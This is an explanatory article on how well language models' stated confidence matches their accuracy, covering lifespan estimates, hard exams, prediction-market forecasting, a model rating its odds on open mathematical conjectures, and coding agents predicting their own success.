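$$p(k,r\mid a,s)=\sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r}\left[\prod_{j=a}^{i-1}\bigl(1-q_j(s)\bigr)\right]q_i(s)$$

The product in brackets is the chance of surviving from age $a$ to age $i$. If 60 percent of 25-year-old men reached 78, and 5 percent of those died at 78, that age would contribute 3 percent to the sum. For the guess in the example, the sum covers ages 73 to 83.

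With these probabilities, Michael and colleagues could compare each stated confidence with the true chance of being right instead of a single right or wrong outcome, so luck doesn't affect the score. They could also find the best possible guess for each question and use its chance of being right to measure how easy the question is. On average, that chance was only 56.8 percent.

The models guessed well. Ten of the eleven chose ages with an average chance of success between 53 and 55 percent, and Llama 3.1 8B's choices averaged 48 percent. Their stated confidence was much less accurate. For a margin of one year, it averaged 34.2 percent, but the true chance was 9.6 percent. For a margin of 20 years, it averaged 80.5 percent, and the true chance was 92.0 percent. Between the narrowest and widest margins, the true chance rose by 82 points, but stated confidence rose by only 46.

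On LifeEval, the models' stated confidence changed with the margin, but too little. This is stronger evidence of a fault than the results on exam questions. A model may have no way to tell that a trivia question is hard for it, but LifeEval questions state the margin and the person's age, and a margin of one year is obviously harder than a margin of 20.

### Reasoning models and chat models

Michael and colleagues divided the models into six chat models and five marketed for reasoning, which can work through a problem at length before answering.

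| LifeEval, average per group | Reasoning models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| True chance of success | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Stated confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| ECE | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Correlation of confidence with true chance | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| Rise in overconfidence with difficulty | 0.17 | 0.73 |

Because the two groups guessed about equally well, the difference in ECE comes almost entirely from their stated confidence. The last row gives the slope of the line relating overconfidence to difficulty. The slope would be 0 if confidence fell by as much as the best achievable chance, and about 1 if confidence did not change with difficulty. Claude Haiku 3's slope was 0.996, so its confidence hardly changed with the difficulty of the question.

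The table's division between chat and reasoning models is imprecise. Gemini 2.5 Flash counts as a chat model in the study, but it can also reason at length, and its slope of 0.19 was the same as o3's. The researchers ran every model except o3 at temperature 0, which Anthropic's interface doesn't allow with extended reasoning, so the two Claude models in the reasoning group probably answered without it. Their low scores on the logic puzzles, 42 and 45 percent, also suggest this. All the models, including the chat models, wrote a short explanation before their guess. The reasoning group's advantage may therefore come partly from its models being newer and stronger in general, and not from long reasoning itself.

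Some models also seem to have remembered the life tables, which are public. Michael and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 look for signs of this in the models' explanations. It found strong evidence in 71 percent of the answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 72 percent of those from DeepSeek-R1 and 50 percent of those from o3, but in none from GPT-4o or Claude Haiku 3. The first three, all reasoning models, had the lowest ECEs on the test. Their ECEs were still low, from 0.029 to 0.050, among answers with no sign of the tables, but each figure comes from 45 answers or fewer. The evidence from Claude Sonnet 3.7 is better because it gave 692 such answers. Its ECE on them was 0.037, compared with 0.084 for GPT-4o on 706. Good calibration on this task evidently doesn't require a memorized table, although having one probably helps.

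LifeEval is closer to a real judgment than trivia is because nobody could know the answers. On a trivia question, a model's confidence is mostly an estimate of whether it can recall the answer. To estimate a lifespan, the model has to start from how often something happens in a population and adjust for the details of the case. An accountant's question about fraud also requires starting from a base rate (the share of cases that involve fraud) and adjusting for the evidence in the invoices.

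But LifeEval gives the model only two facts about each person, and published tables contain the exact frequency for every combination. No table lists how often suppliers with oddly numbered invoices turn out to be committing fraud. The evidence for fraud is also open to interpretation, and someone may have arranged it to mislead. Good results on LifeEval show that a model can turn known frequencies into sensible probabilities, but they are much weaker evidence that it can do so when it has to estimate the frequencies itself.

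### Newer models on easy trivia and very hard exams

Models tested in 2026 can be very well calibrated on easy factual questions. On Meyer and colleagues' trivia questions, stated confidence had an ECE of 0.029 and an AUROC of 0.956 for DeepSeek Flash, and an ECE of 0.048 and an AUROC of 0.937 for Claude Sonnet 5. Both models got more than 90 percent right, so the questions suited a habit of stating high confidence. Rewording a follow-up request for confidence also moved the stated confidence for 4 to 9 percent of the answers across a cutoff of 80 percent.

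Errors in the answer key can make a model look overconfident, since a correct answer stated with 95 percent confidence counts against the model if the key is wrong. Meyer and colleagues checked every answer that automatic scoring had marked wrong. They re-marked four of DeepSeek's answers and three of Sonnet's as correct, and removed one disputed question about the origin of French fries. Accuracy rose from 86 to 91 percent for DeepSeek and from 88 to 92 percent for Sonnet. They didn't check the answers marked correct, so their corrections could only make the models look better.

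Results are far worse at the other end of the scale. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) consists of 2,500 questions at the limits of expert knowledge, from advanced mathematics to the anatomy of hummingbirds. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, a public leaderboard, reports how well models' stated confidence matches their accuracy on it. Its measure is the root mean square calibration error:

$$\text{RMS error}=\sqrt{\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\bigl(\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr)^2}$$

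Squaring gives large gaps more weight, so this figure is never smaller than the ECE for the same bins. For a model that always states 100 percent, both measures equal the error rate. The table pairs the leaderboard's calibration errors with each model's accuracy from AgentWiki's *Humanity's Last Exam*. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the calibration error comes from the exam's Wikipedia article as of March 2026, and the model's release date comes from Epoch AI.

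| Model | Released | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | August 2025 | 31.6% | 49 | 68 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 37.5% | 57 | 62 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 34.4% | 46 | 66 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | 45.9% | 50 | 54 |

Both Gemini models had calibration errors almost as high as if they had stated 100 percent confidence every time. The calibration error fell by 7 points from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the error rate fell by 8, so the newer model's lower calibration error probably came from knowing more answers. When the exam came out in January 2025, calibration errors on the leaderboard were above 80 and accuracy was below 10 percent. Much of the decline in calibration error since then also reflects higher accuracy.

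Hard questions make overconfidence likely, but some models state lower confidence on them. *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, 2025) reported much lower calibration errors for those two models, released in April 2025, than for their predecessors. This fits Michael and colleagues' finding that o3 tended to be underconfident. In late November 2026, the most accurate entry on Scale Labs' leaderboard got 54.8 percent right and had a calibration error of 39. The next two had almost the same accuracy, 46.5 and 46.4 percent, but calibration errors of 20 and 51. The gap between a model's average confidence and its accuracy can't exceed its calibration error, so the better calibrated of these two stated an average confidence of at most 67 percent.

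The way the exam's makers chose questions exaggerates the problem. They accepted a short-answer question for review only if several leading models had got it wrong. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model states 80 percent confidence on 1,000 candidate questions and gets 800 right. Keeping only its failures leaves 200 questions on which it is 80 percent sure and always wrong. The makers did not use newer models to select questions, but those models may share some of the older models' misconceptions. The newer models' calibration errors on the exam are therefore a poor guide to their calibration on difficult questions chosen without regard to whether models got them wrong.

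This exam's answer key also has errors. According to a later version of the Wikipedia article, the research organization FutureHouse suggested in July 2025 that about 30 percent of the text-only chemistry and biology answers could be wrong. Those subjects make up 18 percent of the exam, so this would affect about 5 percent of the questions, far too few to explain a calibration error of 39 or more.

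Leading models had become much more accurate by late 2026. On HLE-Diamond, a refined subset of 1,000 questions, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 gets 80.2 percent right and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, gets 72.2 percent. These scores don't show how well either model's stated confidence matches its accuracy.

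## Forecasts of public events

Forecasts resemble open-ended judgments, except that later events show whether they were right. They should therefore be the best evidence on how models handle real uncertainty, but some researchers find that models are far too confident, while others find that they hedge too much.

Dai, Teehan and colleagues point out in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) that a perfect system would solve every mathematics problem with 100 percent confidence, but that real events involve chance. Even a perfect forecaster would often have to give a probability like 60 percent, so a middling forecast is not necessarily a sign of ignorance.

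Many of the questions come from prediction markets, where traders buy contracts that pay a dollar if an event happens. A price of 70 cents implies a probability of about 70 percent. The markets have precise rules for settling each question, and researchers can use the prices as human forecasts to compare with the model's.

### An ambiguous number in KalshiBench

Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested five models on KalshiBench, a set of 300 questions from Kalshi, a regulated US prediction market. The questions covered events from October and November 2025, after the models' training data ended. The prompts included each question and its rules but no news. About 40 percent of the events happened, so a model that always answered "no" would have been right about 60 percent of the time. The published expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.120 for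 Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.395 for GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning. Nel concludes that all five models are overconfident and that extra reasoning makes calibration worse.

The figure for GPT-5.2 probably reflects the wording of the prompt more than the model itself. The prompt asked for a yes or no, then for a number from 0 to 100 for the model's confidence that the answer was "yes". Suppose the accountant asks whether a supplier will file for bankruptcy by June, and the model replies "no, 90". Taken literally, that means a 90 percent chance of bankruptcy, which contradicts the "no". The natural reading is that the model is 90 percent sure the supplier won't file. The prompt's last line encouraged this reading by telling the models that they should be correct about 70 percent of the time when they were 70 percent confident.

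GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times but gave only one number below 50, so at least 230 of its "no" answers came with a number of 50 or more. The scoring treated each of those numbers as the chance that the event would happen.

Nel's tables imply two different accuracies for GPT-5.2's most confident forecasts. In one table, only 34 percent of the 104 forecasts with confidence from 90 to 100 were correct. In another, 28 percent of its answers above 90 were wrong, so 72 percent were right. The 34 percent seems to be the share of those events that happened. Over all confidence levels, the "correct" forecasts in the first table add up to 121, which is the number of events that happened, whereas GPT-5.2 gave 196 right answers. Most likely, GPT-5.2 stated its confidence in its own answer, whether "yes" or "no", and Nel scored it as the chance of "yes". This is an inference from the totals, not from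 the individual replies, but it is hard to find another explanation that fits them.

Average confidence minus accuracy is a safer measure because it doesn't depend on how a model understood the prompt. In Nel's averages, a number below 50 counts as confidence in "no", so "no, 20" and "no, 80" both become 80 percent.

| Model | "No" answers | Numbers below 50 | Published ECE | Average confidence | Accuracy | Difference |
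|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 191 | 177 | 0.120 | 73.8% | 69.3% | +4.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 204 | 42 | 0.284 | 73.7% | 64.3% | +9.4 |
| Kimi-K2 | 211 | 70 | 0.298 | 79.4% | 67.1% | +12.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 231 | 1 | 0.395 | 80.1% | 65.3% | +14.8 |
| Qwen3 235B | 228 | 117 | 0.297 | 81.7% | 65.7% | +16.0 |

Claude mostly followed the literal instruction, since it gave nearly as many numbers below 50 as "no" answers. The other three models seem to have switched between the two readings of the instruction, so their published ECEs mix two quantities.

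All five models still look overconfident, but by much less than their ECEs suggest. Claude's overconfidence of 5 points is within the margin of error for 300 questions. Its ECE of 0.120 also overstates its miscalibration, because a perfectly calibrated forecaster with the same spread of forecasts would score about 0.06 by chance. GPT-5.2's overconfidence of 15 points is too large to be due to chance. Its average confidence was 77 percent on wrong answers and about 82 percent on right ones, so high confidence was only weak evidence that an answer was right.

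Reading GPT-5.2's numbers as confidence in its own answers also changes its other scores. A rough calculation from the published error rates gives an ECE of about 0.15 and a Brier score of about 0.25, compared with the published Brier score of 0.433. Answering 40 percent every time would have given a Brier score of 0.24, so GPT-5.2 probably did about as well as that, rather than nearly twice as badly.

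Even without its most striking example, Nel's claim about reasoning has some support. The three models that Nel describes as having extended or enhanced reasoning (GPT-5.2, Qwen3 and Kimi-K2) are also the most overconfident by the simpler measure. However, the five models come from five companies and differ in many other ways, so this is weak evidence that reasoning causes the overconfidence.

### How much of the error is calibration

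In a larger test from September 2026, *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) gave six models 3,000 questions from Polymarket, another prediction market, again without news, and asked only for a probability. The market settled about half of the questions after June 2025. On those, four Claude models had Brier scores from 0.183 to 0.192. A forecaster who always gave the overall share of events that happened would have scored about 0.216. The 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's older Qwen2.5 scored about the same (0.210), and the 7-billion version scored worse (0.234).

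The Murphy decomposition, which Allan Murphy published in 1973, shows how much of a Brier score comes from poor calibration and how much from failing to tell which events will happen. It uses $n$ forecasts, grouped by similar probability. Group $k$ has $n_k$ forecasts with an average probability $f_k$, and a share $\bar{o}_k$ of its events happened. The share of all events that happened is $\bar{o}$.

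$$\text{Brier}=\underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_k n_k(f_k-\bar{o}_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}}-\underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_k n_k(\bar{o}_k-\bar{o})^2}_{\text{resolution}}+\underbrace{\bar{o}(1-\bar{o})}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

Reliability measures calibration much as ECE does, but it squares the gaps. A score of 0 is perfect. Resolution is higher when the groups differ more in how often their events happened, and higher resolution lowers the Brier score. Uncertainty depends only on the questions. A forecaster who always states the overall share of events that happened has a reliability and resolution of 0, so their Brier score equals the uncertainty.

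Li and colleagues report the three parts for one model, which they call only "Opus". The table's last row applies the same formula to the groups Nel published for Claude Opus 4.5.

| Forecasts | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus on Polymarket, events up to December 2024 | 0.023 | 0.048 | 0.233 | 0.207 |
| Opus on Polymarket, events after June 2025 | 0.012 | 0.034 | 0.215 | 0.193 |
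| Claude Opus 4.5 on KalshiBench | 0.020 | 0.034 | 0.241 | 0.227 |

A reliability of 0.012 corresponds to a typical gap of about 11 percentage points (the square root of 0.012) between stated probability and observed frequency. Eliminating this error would lower the Brier score only from 0.193 to 0.181. Opus's greater weakness is resolution. A forecaster who knew every outcome would have a resolution equal to the uncertainty, 0.215, and Opus reached about a sixth of that.

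The two tests agree well. Resolution was the same in both, and the poorer reliability on KalshiBench is partly noise, since with only 300 questions chance alone would add about 0.006 to the reliability term. Without access to news, these Claude models were moderately miscalibrated, and their forecasts did little to distinguish events that happened from those that didn't.

On the earlier events, which could have appeared in the model's training data, its forecasts had better resolution but worse reliability. Partial recall of these events may have made the model overconfident.

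Some later events may also have been in the training data. Li and colleagues list training cutoffs after June 2025 for three of the four Claude models, the latest being January 2026 for Sonnet 4.6. This doesn't seem to have helped much, because Opus 4.1 had the best score, 0.183, and the earliest cutoff of the four, March 2025. The newer Opus 4.6 did slightly but significantly worse on the same questions.

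Brier scores depended more on the subject than on the choice of Claude model. Opus 4.1 scored 0.123 on weather and 0.205 on sports. Such differences partly reflect the uncertainty term, since everyone scores low on a subject where nearly every answer is "no". The Claude models also tended to go wrong on the same events. The average correlation between two models' squared errors was 0.53 on the earlier events and 0.75 on the later ones. If the accountant asks a second Claude model about the supplier and gets a similar number, that is less reassuring than two independent experts agreeing.

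### Forecasts with news and market prices

Models that receive current information can be much better calibrated. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) introduces Prophet Arena, a test that also takes its questions from Kalshi. It gives every model the same news and current market prices. The models state a probability for each possible outcome, without a separate yes or no answer, which avoids the ambiguity in KalshiBench. The results below cover 1,367 events that ended before October 11, 2025.

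| Forecaster | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.041 | 0.194 |
| GPT-5 | 0.042 | 0.184 |
| Grok 4 | 0.043 | 0.189 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.060 | 0.219 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.067 | 0.197 |
| Market prices | 0.069 | 0.187 |

All five models were better calibrated than the market. Yang and colleagues chose them to represent the 23 they tested, but the weaker models had ECEs of up to about 0.2, so the result doesn't hold for language models in general.

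The models were given the market's prices, but copying them would have produced the market's ECE of 0.069, so the models must have adjusted the prices in a way that improved calibration. Yang and colleagues found that most models' forecasts were more cautious than the market's and rarely matched its near-certain ones. They showed this only for outcomes that did happen, where a forecaster who was merely less well informed would also look cautious. Still, if the market's prices were somewhat too extreme, moving them toward the middle would have improved calibration.

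Better calibration did not make the models better forecasters than the market. GPT-5's lead in Brier score was well within the margin of error, and betting one dollar per question on its forecasts would have returned 94 cents on average. Some models were more accurate than the market long before an event ended, but market prices reflected late news faster and were more accurate in the last hours, so Yang and colleagues excluded all forecasts from the final three hours.

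In a smaller experiment with 100 events, the researchers varied whether the models received news, market prices, both or neither. Forecasts were worst with neither. Prices alone worked almost as well as both, although adding news made forecast quality more consistent. Much of the good performance in Prophet Arena may therefore come from the traders whose bets set the prices. Sports made up 76 percent of the events, but the overall pattern held when the researchers gave other subjects more weight. The accountant has no market price to help judge whether a supplier's invoices are genuine.

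### Whether models hedge toward 50 percent

Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, complain that language models hedge, which is nearly the opposite of Nel's complaint. They work at Bridgewater AIA Labs and built a forecasting system around OpenAI's o3. Ten copies of the model search the news and forecast independently, and a supervisor model looks up the points on which they disagree. A formula then moves the final probability away from 50 percent, a step Alur and colleagues consider essential because of the hedging. They suspect that RLHF causes the hedging but do not test this, and the reward models discussed earlier pushed stated confidence up.

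One of the two examples of hedging is unconvincing. In a test on past events that limited o3 to information from before late July 2024, the model gave a 60 percent chance that a corporate bond index would rise over the next month, and it did. But o3 had estimated in its reasoning that such gains historically occurred about 61 percent of the time, so 60 percent was a sensible forecast. The other example does show hedging. Asked whether a swimmer would still hold a world record a month later, o3 estimated a more than 99 percent chance that the record would survive any given week. It then lowered its forecast from 98 to 97 percent to allow for unknowns.

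The effect of the formula is better evidence. It turns a forecast $p$ into

$$\hat{p}=\frac{p^{a}}{p^{a}+(1-p)^{a}}, \quad a=\sqrt{3}\approx 1.73$$

With this value of $a$, 60 percent becomes 67, 80 becomes 92 and 90 becomes 98, while 50 is unchanged. For a yes-or-no question, this is the same as lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.58. Anthropic's early chat model needed the opposite correction, a temperature of 2.5, to recalibrate its token probabilities.

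Alur and colleagues tried the formula on ForecastBench, a benchmark that regularly publishes new questions about future events. Its questions come from prediction markets and from regularly updated data, such as economic statistics and share prices. On 498 questions from July 2024, stretching lowered the Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076.

The formula was correcting averages of ten forecasts, so this doesn't show that a single forecast from a model is too cautious. Averages tend to be too cautious even when the individual forecasts are not. Suppose five analysts each find a different piece of evidence that a supplier will go bankrupt, and each puts the chance at 70 percent. Their average is 70 percent, but someone who had seen all five pieces of evidence would probably give a higher number. The ten copies of o3 searched separately, so their average could have been too cautious for the same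 reason.

Stretching also improved people's forecasts. ForecastBench includes answers from superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. Their median forecasts improved most at $a=1.72$, almost exactly the value in the formula. RLHF cannot explain this result, since the forecasters were human. The best value for the AI system was higher, at 2.27, so it may have hedged somewhat more than the superforecasters. Alur and colleagues also call ForecastBench relatively easy, and the hard-easy effect would make forecasters underconfident on easy questions.

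In November 2026 a team that included some of the same researchers found that the same formula slightly harmed forecasts by a newer model, GPT-5.1. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) gave the model a search tool and 1,587 ForecastBench questions from May to July 2026. Stretching worsened its Brier score from 0.1517 to 0.1542. One passage describes these forecasts as averages, but the paper lists 0.1517 as the score for single runs. Averaging ten runs without stretching improved the score to 0.1417. The prompt may also have mattered, since it included a warning that the model would be graded by Brier score and penalized for overconfidence.

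The formula could slightly worsen GPT-5.1's score even if the model's forecasts were a little too cautious. Moving a forecast from 80 to 92 percent improves the expected Brier score only if such events happen more than about 86 percent of the time, halfway between the two numbers. If they happened 83 percent of the time, 80 percent would be slightly too low, but 92 percent would be further off. The result shows that GPT-5.1's forecasts weren't cautious enough to need this much correction, so it is risky to apply a fixed formula from one system to another.

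A more flexible correction takes into account the question as well as the model's stated probability. Dai and colleagues trained a small model, with about a billion parameters, to adjust other models' forecasts in this way. They trained it on both the outcomes of past questions and the spread of human forecasts on them. It generally improved calibration more than standard formulas did, including on questions from Kalshi, which it hadn't trained on.

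On ForecastBench's 498 questions from July 2024, Alur and colleagues' system scored 0.108, superforecasters 0.111, o3 on its own 0.122 and members of the public 0.145. The difference between the system and the superforecasters could easily be chance, so the two were about equally good. On a harder set of questions from a busy prediction market, the system scored 0.126 and the market price 0.111.

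The newest of these ForecastBench results comes from Yuan and colleagues' own method, which scored 0.138 on the 2026 questions. This score can't be compared directly with the earlier 0.108 because the questions were different, and they report no human score for the new ones. GPT-5.1 was also a year old when they published. These scores are therefore weak evidence of how the strongest models of late 2026 compare with superforecasters.

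### What changes the size and direction of the error

Access to news can determine whether a forecasting system beats guessing. Alur and colleagues tested their system on live markets, whose outcomes nobody could yet know. On the 64 that closed within days, it had a Brier score of 0.100 with search and 0.361 without. Always answering 50 percent scores 0.25, so without search the system must have been confidently wrong quite often, even though its makers describe it as too cautious. Its final step, which stretches forecasts away from 50 percent, may have made this worse.

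Removing search did far less harm on ForecastBench, where it raised the score only from 0.114 to 0.123 (lower is better). Many ForecastBench questions concern data series whose past values are a good guide to the next one, while questions from live markets depend more on recent events.

When researchers test models on past events, a web search can reveal the outcome even when it is limited to older pages, because some of those pages were updated later. A model that has seen the answer will look both confident and well calibrated. Alur and colleagues estimate that about 1.7 percent of the search results leaked information, which hardly changed their scores for o3. But OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b seemed to be the best forecaster they tried until they found leaks in 17 percent of its news queries, affecting 57 percent of the questions.

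Models also differ when they receive the same news. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, Lu (2025) gave 12 models questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, along with summaries of relevant articles. Their Brier scores ranged from 0.135 for o3 to 0.274 for GPT-4o mini, which is worse than the score for always forecasting 50 percent (0.25). Lu describes models from 2023 and earlier as often overconfident, tending to give very high or very low probabilities. Differences between generations of models may therefore explain some of the disagreement about hedging.

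The form of the question also affects the score. When Lu asked the models to write a scene in which two famous forecasters discuss the event after it has happened, o3's score worsened from 0.135 to 0.199, even though it had the same articles.

Negating a question can change the forecast. When Yuan and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 separately for the probability that an event would happen and the probability that it would not, the sum typically differed from 100 percent by about 22 points. Forecasts for the negated questions also had a worse Brier score (0.176, compared with 0.152), although each negation only reversed the original question's outcome. When exactly one of a set of outcomes had to happen, the sum of their probabilities typically differed from 100 percent by 47 points.

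Yuan and colleagues trained a small open model to reconcile contradictory answers by reading the reasoning behind each. This lowered the Brier score by 9.3 percent and removed most of the contradictions. When they gave the model only the probabilities, the improvement shrank to 2.7 percent. Most of the benefit therefore came from reweighing the evidence rather than from making the probabilities consistent.

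The accountant can use a simpler version of this. The request should be for the probability that the supplier files for bankruptcy by June 30, rather than for an answer and a confidence, so that it's clear what the number refers to. A second conversation can ask for the probability that the supplier doesn't file. If the replies are 30 and 50 percent, the smallest change that makes them add up to 100 gives 40 and 60. In Yuan and colleagues' test, adjusting sets of related forecasts to make them consistent lowered the Brier score by 2.8 percent, while averaging ten runs of the same question lowered it by 6.6 percent. Neither step guarantees calibration, but after June 30 the accountant can start a record of forecasts and outcomes by noting whether the supplier filed.

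## A model's odds of solving open mathematical problems

A model that states its chance of solving an open mathematical problem is predicting its own work. Later events settle a forecast whatever the forecaster does, whereas only a proof or a counterexample settles an open problem. Nobody has an answer key, but mathematicians can check a proof once it exists.

In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra for 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, which uses differential equations to study curved shapes. The model was to choose conjectures it rated itself at least 50 percent likely to resolve in one or two focused sessions, half of them little known and half fairly well known but not famous. On August 12, 2026, it gave each conjecture a probability of success between 50 and 99 percent. It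 then worked on all of them until September 1, with access to published papers and several copies running in parallel.

The solutions also had to pass a check in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step of a proof. Some of the Lean proofs assume geometric results without proving them because Lean's library doesn't contain them yet.

### Why only 87 problems counted

An audit removed 13 of the 100 conjectures. Eight had already been solved when the model stated its probabilities, six in published work and two by the model while compiling the list. The model had identified three of the eight as solved and rated those at 99 percent, but it had described the other five as open.

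The other five conjectures were badly posed. Three made no clear claim that could be true or false. For the remaining two, the model found answers that were correct for the question as written but missed what the mathematicians meant. In one case, the wording allowed a parameter to be zero, which made the central equation true automatically.

Of the 87 problems left, the model solved 9. People solved three more after August 12, but these count as failures because the forecast was about the model's own success. Without the audit, the model's count would have been 13 out of 100. The audit made little difference to calibration, with an ECE of 0.494 before it and 0.513 after.

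### Inflated probabilities and a partly useful ranking

The model's probabilities for the 87 problems averaged 61.7 percent, so it should have solved about 54. Its actual success rate was 10.3 percent.

| Stated probability | Problems | Average stated | Solved | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 | 17.6% |
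| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 | 0% |

The Brier score was 0.351. A constant estimate of 50 percent would have scored 0.25, and a constant estimate of 10 percent about 0.09. Some of the error comes from the design, because the model could list only problems it rated at 50 percent or more. With nine successes, no set of estimates in that range could have scored below about 0.22.

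Khaitan and colleagues found that the model often treated a plausible reduction as if it were a full proof. A reduction shows that a conjecture would follow from a simpler statement, which still needs a proof. The model reduced the problem with the highest rating, 90 percent, to a set of inequalities that it could not prove. It reduced another, rated at 85 percent, to a question about the signs of two quantities.

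The model's stated confidence was better at ranking the problems (AUROC 0.714) than at predicting how often it would solve them. It solved 4 of the 17 problems it had rated at 75 percent or more (24 percent) and 5 of the other 70 (7 percent), so the ratings would have helped a mathematician with limited time choose which problems to try first.

But that advice rests on nine successes. If they had been spread at random among the 87 problems, at least four would have landed in the top 17 about 7 percent of the time. The problems were also linked, and five of the nine solutions came from two lines of argument. When Khaitan and colleagues allowed for such links, the 95 percent interval for AUROC ran from 0.41 to 0.91, which includes the 0.5 expected by chance. They don't report how much effort the model spent on each problem. If it spent more on the problems it rated highly, that alone could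 have made the ranking look accurate.

Eight of the nine solved problems were from the little-known half of the list. The ninth was rated 50 percent, the lowest rating allowed, so there is almost no evidence that the ranking works on better-known problems. The study also covers only one model and one field, and because it has no ratings below 50 percent, it can't show how often the model would solve problems it rated at 20 percent.

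The evidence for overconfidence is much stronger than the evidence for the ranking. The 95 percent interval for the success rate is 5.5 to 18.5 percent, far below the lowest probability the model could state.

### Choosing cases by confidence selects the overestimates

The model chose these problems because it rated them highly. A problem can get a high rating because it is promising or because the model overestimated the odds of solving it, and a list of highly rated problems includes both kinds.

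Suppose a model looks through 1,000 open problems. It has a 10 percent chance of solving each of 900 hard ones and a 55 percent chance of solving each of 100 promising ones. It rates the promising ones correctly, but it rates 810 of the hard ones slightly too low, at 5 percent, and the other 90 far too high, at 55 percent. It then lists every problem it rated at 50 percent or more.

| Problems | Number | Stated | True chance | Solutions expected by the model | Average number solved |
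|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, rated low | 810 | 5% | 10% | 40.5 | 81 |
| Hard, overrated | 90 | 55% | 10% | 49.5 | 9 |
| Promising | 100 | 55% | 55% | 55 | 55 |
| All | 1,000 | 14.5% | 14.5% | 145 | 145 |
| On the list | 190 | 55% | 34% | 104.5 | 64 |

The model has no bias toward optimism across all 1,000 problems, but it is overconfident by 21 points on the problems on its list. Its estimates were too low for the problems it left out, and this error will go unnoticed unless the model tries some of them.

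A perfectly calibrated model would not have this trouble, because outcomes it gave a 55 percent chance would happen 55 percent of the time, whichever cases it acted on. The errors of the model in the example only cancel out within each kind of problem. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that anyone who picks the option with the best estimate should expect to be disappointed, even if the estimates are unbiased. The paper's remedy is to move each estimate toward what is typical for such options. In the example, someone who knew how rare promising problems are would adjust a stated 55 percent to about 34 percent.

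Selecting estimates with a fixed cutoff also favors overestimates. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, studied programs in which a language model rewrites its own instructions and keeps a new version if it scores better on a small test. Suppose a rewrite lowers accuracy by 5 points, and the test's random error averages zero with a standard deviation of 5 points. By Hu and Tang's formula, when such a rewrite passes as an improvement, its measured gain is about 7.6 points too high on average. Larger tests have less random error, which reduces the overestimation. In the paper's main experiment, the final version's score exceeded its accuracy on new questions by 13 to 20 points when the test had 16 items, and by only 1 to 5 points when it had 256.

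The same kind of selection occurs when an accountant's system investigates only the invoices it rates as very likely fraudulent. False alarms will be more common among them than you would expect from the system's average error over all invoices.

We don't know how much of the 51-point gap in the mathematics study comes from selection, because there is no record of how the model would have rated the problems it left off the list. The problems were also all hard, and the hard-easy effect makes overconfidence likely on any hard set. It helps to look at tasks the model didn't choose.

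### Agents that predict their own success

Several studies have asked agents, models that use tools to carry out a task over many steps, how likely they are to succeed. Most find overconfidence, even when researchers pick the tasks. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 100 programming tasks drawn at random from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of changes to real software projects. A separate copy of each model estimated the chance of success, either before the work began or after seeing the finished code. In a third version, the prompt told the copy to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

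| Model | Tasks solved | Overconfidence before | Overconfidence after | After looking for bugs | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | +35 | +39 | +26 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | +77 | +55 | +40 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | +37 | +34 | +20 | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Gemini's estimates before the work averaged 99 percent, which left almost no room to rank the tasks. Seeing the finished code didn't help any model rank them better, though with 100 tasks the differences are within the margin of error. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a plausible-looking solution reassures the reviewer, much as plausible reductions seem to have misled the model in geometric analysis.

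Looking for bugs lowered all three models' estimates. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates fell equally for good and bad code, so they became less inflated but no more useful for telling the two apart. The other two models' estimates fell more for bad code than for good code, but that difference could be due to chance.

Smaller models tend to be worse at estimating their odds of success. Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, asked three models how likely they were to complete tasks that require typing commands into a computer's terminal. The large open model GLM-5.2 was overconfident by 13 points on the easier of two benchmarks and 15 on the harder one. The much smaller Qwen3.5-9B was overconfident by 38 and 41 points. On one task, both models gave themselves an 88 percent chance, but GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

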